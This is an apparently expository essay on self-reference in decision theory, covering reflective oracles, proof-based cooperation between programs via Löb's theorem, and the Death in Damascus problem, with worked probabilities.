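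If the program always finishes, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below p. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. If the program might run forever, the oracle chooses a probability consistent with the outputs the program does produce.

A contrary program asks the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above one half, then does the opposite of the answer. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would answer yes and the program would never output 1. If it were below one half, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output 1. The only consistent probability is one half, with the oracle answering yes half of the time. The program's question has the same structure as the probabilistic liar π.

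Such oracles exist, but no program can compute one. A program can produce a series of guesses that converges to each of the oracle's probabilities, but it can't compute how close those guesses are.

An agent with a reflective oracle can consider hypotheses about a world that contains agents like itself. AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment but is not itself computable, cannot do this. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a reflective version of AIXI as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, mainly because programs can approximate it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a related oracle for predictors and proves that there is one that allows for worlds where agents use the same predictor.

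Kusum shows that this also helps with ordinary prediction. She studies a predictor that mixes all the hypotheses a reflective oracle allows, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. A hypothesis with a 20-bit description can never have given the observed data more than 2²⁰ (about a million) times the probability that the predictor gave the same data. The predictor is one of these hypotheses, so other hypotheses can use its forecasts.

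Suppose every second bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the rest follow no computable rule. The original form of Solomonoff induction, the standard theory of ideal prediction, can fail to learn this pattern. Kusum compares a predictor with a hypothesis that follows the pattern where it applies and copies the predictor everywhere else. The two differ only on the repeated bits, where the predictor can't do much worse than the hypothesis, so it learns the pattern.

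Reflective oracles do not all answer every self-referential question the same way. If a program asks an oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, and then outputs 1 exactly when the oracle says yes, it may output 1 always, never, or half of the time, depending on the oracle. The definition doesn't favour any of these outcomes.

Random answers can also reduce an agent's reward. Suppose an agent uses the oracle to face the adversarial offer and chooses each option half of the time. If a separate run of its program, with its own random numbers, determines the risky option's reward, that reward averages 0.5 and the agent loses nothing. If the agent's actual choice determines it, the risky option gives 0 whenever the agent takes it. The agent's average reward is then 0.25, half of what the learning agent gets.

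### Programs that cooperate because they can prove it

The argument that makes a program take the 5 can also make two programs cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Say they get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

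Now suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. If each one ran the other, neither would ever finish. Instead, each follows the rule "cooperate if F proves that the other program cooperates, and otherwise defect". Let C be the sentence "both programs cooperate". If F proves C, then each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and C is true. This reasoning can be carried out in F, so F proves "if C is provable, then C". By Löb's theorem, F proves C, so both programs cooperate.

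If F is sound, such a program never cooperates with one that defects, because F would have to prove a false statement. The programs don't have to be identical, as long as F can prove what each will do.

The program's default action matters a great deal. Suppose two programs both follow the more trusting rule "defect if F proves that the other program defects, and otherwise cooperate". If F proves that both programs defect, both find the proof and defect. By Löb's theorem, F does prove this, so both defect.

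Real programs can't search forever, and Löb's theorem doesn't guarantee that the proof is short enough to find. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for programs with limited resources, such as programs that each check all proofs of up to k symbols. The proof uses a sentence Ψ, which *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) paraphrases as "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate."

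In outline, suppose Ψ has a proof well within the limit. A slightly longer proof shows that the proof of Ψ exists, and the two together prove that the programs cooperate. If this combined proof is still within the limit, both programs find it and cooperate. So if Ψ has such a proof, the programs cooperate. That statement is Ψ itself, so the argument has proved Ψ. Although k appears in the argument, the argument doesn't get much longer as k grows, because even a very large number takes few digits to write. For a large enough k, the argument therefore fits within the limit and the programs cooperate.

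*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* leaves open whether there is a more direct proof that refers to itself as a whole instead of using a sentence like Ψ.

The number of strings to check can grow exponentially with k, so programmers look for shortcuts. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the interviewer, Daniel Filan, recalls a tournament of such programs. Many entrants cooperated if the opponent's code contained text that would, on its own, mean cooperation. Filan says this doesn't quite make sense on reflection. An opponent could include the text in code that never runs, and then defect.

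Programs can also learn to cooperate without proofs. Oesterheld and colleagues show that two of their learning agents can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee for itself. These patterns include cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but also many worse ones, and the theory doesn't predict which one the agents will reach.

### Death in Damascus

In a case that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978, a man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already chosen where to wait by predicting where the man will go, and his predictions are very reliable. If the man expects to flee, he has reason to think that Death will be in Aleppo, so he would rather stay, and if he expects to stay, he would rather flee. Choosing either city gives him evidence that the other is safer,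 much as holding any confident opinion about π makes that opinion false.

Suppose Death predicts correctly 90% of the time, and let q be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. The chance that Death is in Aleppo is then

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

If the man holds this chance fixed while he compares the cities, his chance of survival is 0.9 − 0.8q in Aleppo and 0.1 + 0.8q in Damascus. At q = 0.9, these are 0.18 and 0.82, so he changes his mind. As he becomes more inclined to stay, Damascus looks more dangerous. Brian Skyrms and others have proposed that an agent should deliberate by moving gradually towards whichever option looks better, until neither does. This happens here at q = 0.5, where both cities offer a 50% chance of survival.

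This gives the man a stable state of mind, but he still has to either go to Aleppo tomorrow or stay. If he finds himself on the road to Aleppo, he has new evidence that Death is there, and his chance of survival drops to 10%. The same happens if he stays. The 50% estimate was accurate only while he didn't know what he would do.

The man can do better by tossing a coin. If Death can predict that he will toss a coin but not how it will land, he survives half the time. He also has no reason to turn back on the way to Aleppo, because the result gives him no evidence about where Death is. If Death can also predict how the coin will land, the man's chance of survival is 10% again.

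| How he decides | What Death can predict | His chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberates until q = 0.5, then goes somewhere | His final choice, 90% of the time | 10% |
| Tosses a coin | That he will toss it, but not the result | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | The result, 90% of the time | 10% |

The two methods also differ when the cities aren't equally attractive. Suppose survival is worth 1 and the unpleasant journey to Aleppo subtracts 0.1. Deliberation now settles when q, his probability of going to Aleppo, is about 0.44, where 0.8 − 0.8q = 0.1 + 0.8q and he is indifferent between the cities. But people who stay in Damascus average 0.1 and people who flee average 0, so an agent who judged each action by the results that usually accompany it would stay.

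Following a fair coin would be worth 0.45 on average. But when it sends him to Aleppo, he will think Death is equally likely to be in either city and that staying would save him the journey. If Death can foresee that he will ignore the coin, Death will wait in Damascus. The man would do better to toss the coin in front of a driver who will take him wherever it says.
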